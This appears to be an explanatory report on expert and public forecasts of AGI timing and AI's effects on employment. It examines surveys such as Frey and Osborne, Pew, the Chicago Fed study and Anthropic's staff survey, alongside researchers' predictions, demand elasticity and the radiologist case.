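The recent misses are limited evidence that AGI will arrive much sooner than the panel expects, because nearly all of the forecasts that proved too slow concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The mathematical results do count against any late date that depended on AI being unable to do original mathematics. But Levermore found that researchers had been too optimistic about robots, and HLMI can't arrive until machines can do every physical task. Researchers could therefore have been decades too late in their forecasts about theorems and still be accurate about HLMI, or even too early. The LEAP definition excludes physical work, so the mathematical results are a better reason to bring that date forward than the one for HLMI.

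Few of the long-range forecasts can be checked yet. In 2016 researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and it didn't arrive. That was the most likely outcome whether the right figure was 10% or 1%. The 2023 survey gives a 10% chance by 2027, and if HLMI hasn't arrived by then, the result will be nearly as uninformative.

Sudden revisions are a better reason to doubt the forecasts. The average moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and one year of progress should not have moved it that far if the 2022 respondents had properly accounted for where language models were heading. Either that year was extraordinary or many researchers had not thought very carefully about the question. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since only 7.6% of Grace and colleagues' 2023 respondents said they had given the timing of HLMI a great deal of thought. Grace recommends treating the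 results as rough estimates.

Readers can't work out whose AGI date to trust from who forecasts the next year well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI after 2030 answered the year's questions slightly more accurately than people who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Both might predict next year's benchmark scores correctly, because their disagreement is about how much the economy and AI research will change once models reach those scores.

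## What do surveys of researchers say about jobs?

A forecast about jobs depends on what machines will be able to do and on how employers, customers and workers will respond. AI researchers have special knowledge only of the machines, and for years survey teams mostly asked them about that. Journalists and politicians then drew their own conclusions about employment. More recent surveys include direct questions about employment, and the most detailed one relies mainly on economists.

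### How 70 labels became 47% of jobs

The best-known number in the jobs debate began with opinions about 70 occupations. In September 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, published *The Future of Employment*. They estimated that 47% of US workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, using these steps:

1. They combined O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations, with employment figures. This gave them 702 occupations.
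2. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought the computer-controlled equipment of the time could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only occupations they felt sure about.
3. For every occupation, Frey and Osborne took nine O*NET ratings of abilities that computers lacked, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others.
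4. They trained a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from the ratings. The model then gave all 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, which was high if an occupation's ratings resembled those of occupations labelled 1.
5. They added up the workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it put them in the right order about 90% of the time. The model had therefore learned to reproduce the researchers' labels, but the test didn't show whether those labels were right. Any mistake in the 70 labels would also have affected the model's estimates for similar occupations among the other 632.

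Frey and Osborne estimated that automating 47% of jobs would be technically possible over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two. They did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, though many newspapers reported that robots would take 47% of jobs. A restaurant that could replace its cooks with a machine might keep the cooks because the machine costs more or customers dislike it. The estimate also leaves out any new jobs that automation creates.

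The 47% figure counts everyone in occupations with a probability above 0.7 and nobody else, so it isn't an average risk. Each probability is the one the model gives that the whole occupation belongs with those labelled 1, not the share of its workers that machines could replace.

Assuming that an occupation will be automated either entirely or not at all greatly changes estimates of how many jobs are at risk. Two bookkeepers may have the same job title, but one enters figures all day while the other spends half the week advising clients. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on the tasks individual workers do, and estimated that only 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation.

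The nine ratings also reflected what computers were bad at in 2013. The model gave telemarketers a 99% chance of being automatable and developers of software applications 4%. Now that agents write most of the code at AI companies, 4% looks too low, even though people there still decide what to build and check the results.

### Other researchers, other estimates

Walsh tested how much the labels depend on who provides them. In a 2017 survey, he asked 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of a news article about AI which of the same 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades.

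On average, the robotics researchers classed 29 of the 70 occupations as at risk of automation, the AI researchers 31 and the readers between 36 and 37. Frey and Osborne's group had labelled roughly half as automatable, which was closer to the readers' average than to the specialists'. Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate might well have been lower if they had used labels from the researchers Walsh surveyed. Those researchers still thought that more than 40% of these occupations were at risk, but the 70 were not a random sample, so that figure is weak evidence about the share of all jobs at risk.

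Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, asking about tasks rather than jobs, and published the results in 2020. The median respondent thought AI could already do about 22% of the tasks people were paid for, and that this would rise to 40% within five years and 60% within ten. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to do 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50.

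Those last two forecasts correspond to 2043 and 2068. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a later date, 2116, for a 50% chance of full automation of labour, but that required automating every occupation, and the last 1% of tasks could include the hardest ones. One of the three conferences was about building human-level AI, and its attendees gave earlier dates than the others, as did attendees of a similar conference in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

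These forecasts are hard to score because no one keeps a list of every paid task. It is also unclear what 60% of tasks would mean for employment. Suppose a nurse spends three hours of an eight-hour shift on paperwork and AI takes over all of it. The hospital could employ fewer nurses or have the same nurses spend more time with patients. AI researchers have no particular expertise in predicting which the hospital would choose.

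### Pew's comparison of experts and the public

Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts directly about jobs, for a report published in April 2025. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at AI conferences. The table shows the share of each group who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, first overall and then for particular occupations.

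| | US public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Factory workers | 67% | 60% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Software engineers | 48% | 50% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |

The experts were less worried than the public about jobs overall, even though they were much more likely to expect job losses among truck drivers and lawyers. These answers are compatible, because someone can expect AI to replace many truck drivers and also expect cheaper transport to create jobs elsewhere. The public's answers are harder to explain, since most people expected fewer jobs overall but only a third expected fewer for truck drivers. They may have been thinking of other occupations, or may not have followed progress in self-driving vehicles.

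Pew also found that 73% of the experts, but only 23% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The experts were probably better informed about the technology, but many earned a living from it and had little reason to fear losing their own jobs. Pew collected the answers just as the first reasoning models appeared, when AI was much less useful for software engineering than it is now.

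"Fewer jobs" could mean anything from a 1% fall to the loss of most jobs, so the percentages don't show how large a change the experts expected.

### The Chicago Fed study

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked for numerical forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. They used answers from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The paper usually groups the 52 people from AI companies and policy research as "AI experts".

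Respondents were paid, spent about eight hours on the questionnaire on average, and explained their reasoning. This probably produced more careful answers than a short survey would, but few people agreed to take part. The final sample of 121 economists and AI experts was about 2.5% of those invited. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, calls the participants "leading economists". That is a little generous, because only two came from the study's list of well-known economists and 42% had fewer than 1,000 citations. The economists who took part were also more junior and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted their answers to correct for this.

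Everyone read descriptions of three levels that AI might reach by 2030 and estimated how likely each was to best match reality. The table gives some of the examples and the economists' average probabilities.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does nearly all freelance jobs that take five days | Surpasses every freelance software engineer |
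| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Robots | Unload the dishwasher in some homes | Do dishes as fast as people; taxis drive anywhere | Can help in any home or factory |
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it. Agents have improved so much since the survey began that the slow scenario's description of software may already be out of date. Robots are much further behind. All the groups thought rapid progress was the least likely of the three scenarios, with superforecasters giving it a 12.6% chance and the public 18.1%.

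### Who would still be working?

The study's main measure of work is the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It can show job losses that the unemployment rate misses. Suppose 62 out of 100 adults are in the labour force and three of them are unemployed, a rate of 4.8%. If seven of the workers lose their jobs and stop looking, participation falls from 62% to 55%, but unemployment rises only to 5.5% (three out of 55).

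The US labor force participation rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The table shows each group's median forecasts, first without assuming a scenario and then assuming rapid AI progress by 2030.

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 54.6% |
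| General public | 62.0% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 57.7% |

In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast is a fall of seven percentage points by 2050, from 62% in February 2026. In the slow scenario, it is a fall of 2.8 points, to 59.2%, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. This is 60% of the decline in the rapid scenario, though they describe it as "roughly half". Among today's 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

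This estimate depends on the assumption that AI has almost no effect on participation in the slow scenario. If AI pushes some people out of work even then, the true share is higher. The Congressional Budget Office expects participation to be about 62% in 2050, well above the economists' forecast for slow progress. By that projection, ageing would explain almost none of the seven-point fall. Karger and colleagues also warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways from one with slow progress.

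The economists were less certain than their medians suggest. For 2050 with rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute gives an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. When Karger and colleagues combined everyone's probabilities, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

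Even with rapid progress, the economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050. They expected typical household income to rise to about $100,000 in today's terms, from $80,610 in 2023, and workers' share of national income to fall from 55% to 45%. They expected the economy to grow by about 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% when no scenario was assumed. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that businesses took decades to make good use of earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers.

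The economists' forecasts for different kinds of work don't closely follow what AI is good at. In the rapid scenario, they expected skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while business and analytical jobs stayed at around 20%. The superforecasters expected those office jobs to fall to 16%, and the AI experts expected 18%. Karger and colleagues also compared the economists' forecasts for 43 groups of occupations with a measure of how much LLMs could speed up each group's tasks, and found no relationship. Exposure to AI is only one of many reasons an occupation might grow or shrink. For instance, an ageing population needs more nurses, even if AI speeds up some of their work.

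The economists also preferred smaller remedies than the public did. About 72% supported paying to retrain displaced workers, which they thought would raise participation by one percentage point by 2030 in the rapid scenario. They expected a federal job guarantee to raise it by two points, but only 13.7% supported one, compared with 57.1% of the public.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

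Two economists might disagree about employment in 2050 because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most disagreement was about AI. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they are spread, into separate parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

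Y is the outcome, such as participation in 2050, and S is the AI scenario. The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. Karger and colleagues then divided each term into individual forecasters' uncertainty and the disagreement among forecasters.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben both expect participation of 55% after rapid progress and 60% otherwise. Ann gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Ben gives it 30%, so their overall forecasts are 59.5% and 58.5%. Their forecasts differ by only one point, although Ben thinks rapid progress is three times as likely. Suppose Carla and Dan both assume rapid progress, but Carla expects participation of 62% and Dan expects 50%. Their forecasts differ by 12 points because they disagree about what AI would do to the economy.

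The economists' disagreements were mostly like Carla and Dan's. The table shows what contributed to the variance in their forecasts of participation.

| Source of the variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
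| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

For 2050, disagreement about economic effects contributed around 200 times as much to the variance in economists' forecasts as disagreement about AI progress. But most of the variance came from individual economists being unsure what would happen even if they knew how far AI had progressed.

The method probably understates disagreement about AI. Respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast, so Karger and colleagues had to treat slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. If two economists' forecasts differ because one expects slow progress and the other moderate, the method counts that as disagreement about economics. The economists disagreed much more about the chance of slow progress, which the middle half put between 17% and 60%, than about the chance of rapid progress, which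 the middle half put between 7% and 20%.

This is unlikely to reverse the result. The median forecasts for participation in 2050 differ by only 4.2 points even between the slow and rapid scenarios, so moving from a 17% to a 60% chance of slow progress would change a typical forecast by less than two points. By comparison, the standard deviation of the economists' disagreement within scenarios is about four points.

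The scenarios also describe AI only in 2030 and leave the next 20 years open, so two economists who agreed about 2030 could still picture very different machines in 2050. That may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios is so much greater for 2050. But the 2030 forecasts don't have this problem, and in them disagreement about economics still contributes dozens of times as much as disagreement about AI.

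Karger and colleagues acknowledge that each scenario combines office work with robotics, so respondents may have imagined different mixtures of abilities. They think this mattered little, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. They also discarded between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the probabilities were inconsistent with one another.

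Results from the LEAP panel support the study's conclusion. In February 2026, the panel's respondents gave rapid progress a higher probability than the study's participants had, but the two groups' economic forecasts were much the same. If beliefs about AI were the main influence on economic forecasts, the forecasts should have differed more.

### Anthropic asks its own staff

Seven months later, Anthropic published a survey that seems to support Cunningham. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions in August 2026. The adults came from an online panel and were weighted to match the US population, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean summary. The employees came from every department, so many of them are not researchers.

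The two groups had similar views of what AI can do today but expected very different progress.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working hours AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers only) | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030 | 5% (workers only) | Over half |
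| Say a work task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (of those who use AI at work) | 59% |

Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in what they expect AI to do but have similar views on how automation of their own work relates to unemployment. According to 박, they think the groups have different experiences of AI, and they see no sign of different theories of the labour market.

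Anthropic's staff have unusual experience. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Someone who manages several agents all day may see what AI can do sooner than other people, but may also overestimate how easily a hospital or a building firm could work the same way.

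The company also has an interest in the results. Investors may value it more highly if they believe AI will soon do most office work, but predictions of mass unemployment could encourage governments to regulate it. Two of the five authors are professors, Charles Jones at Stanford and Anton Korinek at the University of Virginia, but Korinek also advises Anthropic on economics. The company describes the answers as its employees' own views, not its official forecast.

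The survey's most striking figures are for economic growth. Sacher and colleagues calculated them by putting each person's answers about AI into an economic model, which produced median growth in 2030 of 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median for 2030 was 2.4%. The model's assumptions probably explain much of the difference, though different samples and dates might explain part of it. Respondents may also not have realised how much growth their answers implied, or may have expected obstacles that the model leaves out.

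### Do the two findings conflict?

The two studies seem to give opposite answers because they measured different things. Karger and colleagues calculated why individual economists disagreed. Sacher and colleagues compared the averages of two large groups, and averages can hide most of the disagreement within each group.

Suppose that in both groups, people who expect AI to do ten percentage points more of their work expect unemployment to be one point higher. The average American worker expects AI to do 28% of their work and the average Anthropic employee expects 75%, so their unemployment forecasts would differ by almost five points, entirely because of that difference. But among the Americans who answered 28%, some might expect unemployment of 4% and others 20%. Karger and colleagues' method would then still show a great deal of disagreement about economics, even though the link between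 the two forecasts is the same in both groups.

The link could also have other explanations. A person alarmed by AI may give high answers to both questions without having reasoned from one to the other. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the US adults chose "don't know", according to 박, and the analysis left those answers out. Staff didn't have that option and could only skip a question. The public may therefore have less settled views about unemployment than the comparison suggests.

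박 reports that beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference in implied growth in Anthropic's survey. Capabilities don't explain all of that difference either, because time saved also depends on how well a workplace uses AI and how long people spend checking its work. Karger and colleagues would count some of that as an economic effect.

Both findings can therefore be right. Different expectations of AI progress may explain most of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public, even if economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI. The result about economists is stronger evidence about the source of disagreement, because Karger and colleagues asked people to assume the same level of AI before comparing their forecasts. But the sample was small, and most of the economists gave low probabilities to the rapid progress that many people at AI companies expect.

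A better test would be to ask Anthropic's staff to forecast unemployment under the economists' three scenarios. The closest substitute is the group of 52 AI experts in the Chicago Fed study, about half of whom worked at AI companies. Assuming rapid progress, they expected unemployment of 8% in 2050, compared with the economists' 6%. The two groups therefore still differed somewhat after reading the same description of AI.

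## Why do prominent researchers disagree about job losses?

The economists and AI experts in the Chicago Fed study differed by only two percentage points in their forecasts of 2050 unemployment under rapid AI progress. Some prominent researchers disagree much more. Dario Amodei has warned that US unemployment could reach 10% to 20% by about 2030, while Yann LeCun thinks Amodei doesn't understand the labour market. Such researchers disagree about how good AI will become, and they also make different assumptions about what customers will buy, how quickly employers will change, and whether displaced workers will find other work.

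### Amodei's warning and its revisions

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He thought it quite possible that AI would cure cancer and make the economy grow by 10% a year while a fifth of people had no job. He also accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" the danger.

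Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei repeated the prediction about entry-level jobs in January 2026, again with a range of one to five years. Because he repeated it eight months later, the end of the range moved from May 2030 to January 2031. In the essay that repeats the prediction, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he also warns readers that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

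By May 2026 he sounded more hopeful. He argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% will grow to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). But in the same remarks he said AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unfamiliar ways (Fortune, 2026).

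A month later Amodei was gloomier again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses despite everyone's efforts, perhaps because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. He proposed wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if demand for labour fell permanently, a universal basic income. In *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), Anthropic admits that it can't tell how much displacement to expect. In September the company outlined three levels of disruption to US jobs. Jassem (2026) covered them in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, under a headline that gave a timeframe of four years.

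The statements of May and June 2026 don't strictly contradict the 2025 warning, which said only what AI "could" do. But the "decent possibility" will be much harder to prove wrong because, unlike the 2025 warning, it has no numbers or deadline.

### What the others have said

Hinton's public predictions are as bleak as Amodei's but usually have no date. Fortune (2025) quotes his forecast that rich people will use AI to replace workers, causing "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". He blamed capitalism for this, not AI. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right*, Fore (2025) reports that by December Hinton believed technology companies were betting on AI replacing a lot of workers, but stressed that nobody has any idea what will happen ten years from now.

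Hinton expects AI to shrink some occupations but not others. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025, he described a niece who answers letters of complaint for a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes and now takes five, so her employer needs far fewer people to do her job. But if AI made doctors five times as efficient, he said, patients would get more health care, because people want almost unlimited amounts of it.

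Bengio said on the same podcast in December 2025 that AI would keep taking over work done at a keyboard unless research hit an obstacle, and that physical jobs would last longer mainly because robotics is less advanced. The *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs, was more cautious two months later. It found no effect on overall employment so far and said economists disagreed about future effects.

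At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he expected AI to start affecting junior jobs and internships that year. He thought AI would create better jobs in the near term, as earlier technologies had, but called the period after AGI uncharted territory. Karpathy looks at one occupation at a time. In his October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said call-centre work was a good candidate for automation because its tasks are short, similar and purely digital. Even there, he expected AI to handle perhaps 80% of the work, while people supervised it and did the rest.

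Ng is the most optimistic of the group about jobs. In March 2025 he wrote that telling people not to learn programming because AI would automate it would be remembered as some of the worst career advice ever given. In early 2026 he called fears of AI-driven job losses overblown so far. He expects demand to shift towards people who can use AI, which could benefit him because he sells courses on using it.

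LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that AI would not put a lot of people out of work permanently. He has since advised people to ignore AI researchers on this subject, himself included, and to listen to economists who have spent their careers on it, such as Philippe Aghion, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor.

The advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle much, because economists disagree too. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) sorts the main participants into three camps and puts an economist in each. Anton Korinek is alarmed, Acemoglu is patient, and Autor is excited about what AI could do for workers under the right conditions. Brynjolfsson, another economist LeCun names, co-wrote the most influential study suggesting that AI is already hurting young workers.

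### From tasks to jobs

Most economists in this debate start with tasks. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* summarises a framework that Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2019. In it, machines take over some tasks from people (the displacement effect), and new technology creates tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Cheaper production may also lead customers to buy more. Whether employment rises or falls depends on the balance of all three.

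A task that AI can't do becomes a bottleneck. Suppose a lawyer spends three hours drafting a will and one hour interviewing the client. If AI does the drafting, the lawyer can prepare four times as many wills, and interviewing time limits the output. The firm keeps all its lawyers if demand for wills also quadruples, but needs only a quarter of them if demand stays the same. In *LAIbor Economics*, lecture slides for a labour economics course, Autor (2026) links bottlenecks to demand for labour, but asks whether a bottleneck always makes the remaining workers scarcer.

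If automation leaves only the easy part of a job, many more people can do it and pay may fall. For example, satellite navigation removed the need for taxi drivers to memorise a city, so almost anyone with a car could become one. A forecast about the number of jobs can therefore be right even if the people in those jobs become poorer.

### A worked example of demand

Suppose AI cuts the labour needed to prepare a tax return by 60%, and competition makes prices fall by the same proportion. The price is now 0.4 of what it was. How many more returns customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e stays constant, sales become 0.4^(−e) times their old level. Each return needs 0.4 times as much labour, so employment becomes:

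0.4 × 0.4^(−e) = 0.4^(1−e)

| Elasticity (e) | Sales, compared with before | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | −60% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | −37% |
| 1 | 2.5 times | None |
| 1.5 | 4.0 times | +58% |

The same technology can therefore eliminate more than a third of the jobs in one industry and increase jobs by more than half in another. Employment grows when the elasticity is above 1. This is the Jevons paradox that Amodei mentioned in May. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Hinton's niece and his doctors are at opposite ends of the table, since cheaper replies don't lead people to write more complaints.

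Tawil gives a similar example of demand that hardly responds to price. If a supermarket replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and one employee to watch them, each remaining worker serves more customers, but nobody buys more groceries because of the kiosks. Something like this happened to hand-weavers in the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply after mechanised looms spread.

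The optimistic rows of the table make the generous assumption that the price of a tax return falls by 60%. If wages are only half the cost of a return and other costs stay the same, the price falls by 30%. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise to only 1.7 times their original level, and employment falls by 32% instead of rising by 58%. The elasticity would have to reach about 2.6 to prevent job losses. If the company keeps the savings as profit, as Hinton expects, the price doesn't fall and 60% of the jobs disappear.

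Amodei's hopeful argument depends on demand growing even more. If AI does 90% of a job and each worker becomes ten times as productive, customers must buy ten times as much for everyone to stay employed. If they buy only three times as much, 70% of the workers lose their jobs.

### If AI can also do the new work

The formula assumes that every extra tax return still needs some human labour, and it gives strange results as that amount approaches zero. If AI does 99% of the work and the elasticity is 1.5, the formula predicts ten times as many jobs, because sales rise a thousandfold. If AI does all of the work, there are no jobs, however much customers buy. Because the outcome depends on the last 1%, researchers who disagree about AI's remaining weaknesses also disagree about employment.

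New occupations may not help either. Tawil notes that about 60% of workers in 2018 worked in occupations that did not exist in 1940, which is the best historical reason to expect new work. But in every earlier case machines couldn't do the new work, so employers had to hire people for it. In January Amodei argued that AI is different. According to Ojha's summary in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, people who lose jobs in one profession usually move to a similar one, such as from finance to consulting, but AI could affect all these professions at once and also do many of the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise take.

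Economists often answer with comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at everything, the supply of computers would be limited, so it would be most profitable to use them where their advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. The argument is sound, but it offers more reassurance about employment than about wages. If an AI system can tutor a child for $2 an hour, few parents will pay a person much more than that for the same lesson. Amodei doesn't reject comparative advantage outright, but he thinks the pace of AI could overwhelm it.

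Some work may be safe because customers want a person to do it. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines predictions from many forecasters. They expect only a few teaching jobs to disappear, even though teachers' tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do, because they think parents and schools will want human beings in classrooms. Warehouse workers score low on most measures of exposure to AI, but the forecasters expect robots to start replacing more of them by 2035.

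### How quickly organisations change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are Tawil's main examples of the patient camp, which expects AI to displace and assist workers over several decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their position and compares AI with electricity and the internet. Both transformed the economy, so a technology can be "normal" in their sense and still be important.

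In November 2026, after a year of rapid progress, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their argument with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than its abilities will. They criticise both executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want to preserve existing professions exactly as they are.

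Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want to ask next whether testing could become faster, so they treat delays like this as something people can reduce. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote.

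Recent experience in companies gives them some support. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives at very different businesses say a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times as productive. But the rest of the company can't make use of the gains, they say, and the teams quarrel with the legal, marketing and sales departments whose work they have started doing. Mollick blames this partly on AI products that serve one user at a time. These are executives' anecdotes, but they fit Metaculus's figure that only 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026.

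One good reply is that new companies don't have old departments to reorganise, so a business designed around AI could take customers from established ones before they adapt. Even this takes time, as one Metaculus forecaster points out. The number of people processing photographs fell by half between 2010 and 2015, after digital cameras had already made most of their work obsolete. The other good reply is that if AI can eventually do the work, slow adoption only postpones job losses.

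Delaying job losses can still prevent much of the harm. An occupation that shrinks by half over 25 years loses 2.7% of its workers a year. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5% retire each year, so employers could achieve nearly all of that decline by not replacing them. An occupation that shrinks by half in five years loses 13% a year, and most of those people have to find other work. Amodei and Kapoor could therefore agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about how many people it will make unemployed.

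### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made his failed prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said people should stop training them immediately. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. He compared the profession to the cartoon coyote that has already run off a cliff but hasn't looked down.

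In November 2017, Andrew Ng's group at Stanford announced a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, and Ng asked on Twitter whether radiologists should be worried about their jobs.

Radiologists did well instead. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. That September, Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Average pay had reached about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose roughly 36% over the same period, so real pay rose by about 9%. Many hospitals still had vacancies they couldn't fill.

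Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he expected radiologists working with AI to become more efficient and accurate.

This is a fair correction, but the timing wasn't the only mistake. Mousa cites a study that found radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues, supervising scans and teaching. If AI had taken over every image in 2021 and demand had stayed the same, hospitals would still have needed 64% of their radiologists. If demand had instead grown by 56%, they would have needed all of them.

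AI did not take over every image either. Most of the approved tools detected one kind of problem in one kind of scan, and they often worked less well outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. Regulators and insurers usually wanted a doctor to sign the report. In a Swedish trial of breast screening published in 2023, AI cut the reading workload by 44%. The same cut across all images would free about 16% of a radiologist's time, which an ageing population that needs more scans could easily use up.

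The radiology case is strong evidence that a researcher can understand a technology very well and still badly misjudge its effect on an occupation. It is weaker evidence about the systems of 2026. A program that only finds nodules in lungs can't take over the other 64% of the job, whereas a general model can also read a patient's history, draft the report and answer another doctor's questions. Radiology also has licences, legal liability and rising demand, which few call centres have. People remember the radiologists partly because the forecast about them failed so clearly, and an occupation that did decline, such as photographic processing, is likely to get less attention.

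### Layoffs and hiring in 2026

US labour market data for late 2026 are mixed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Revisions also removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October totals. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026).

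Analysts disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because he thought employers had almost nobody left to hire. A labour force can shrink because discouraged workers give up, as someone worried about AI might suspect happened here, or because of retirement and lower immigration.

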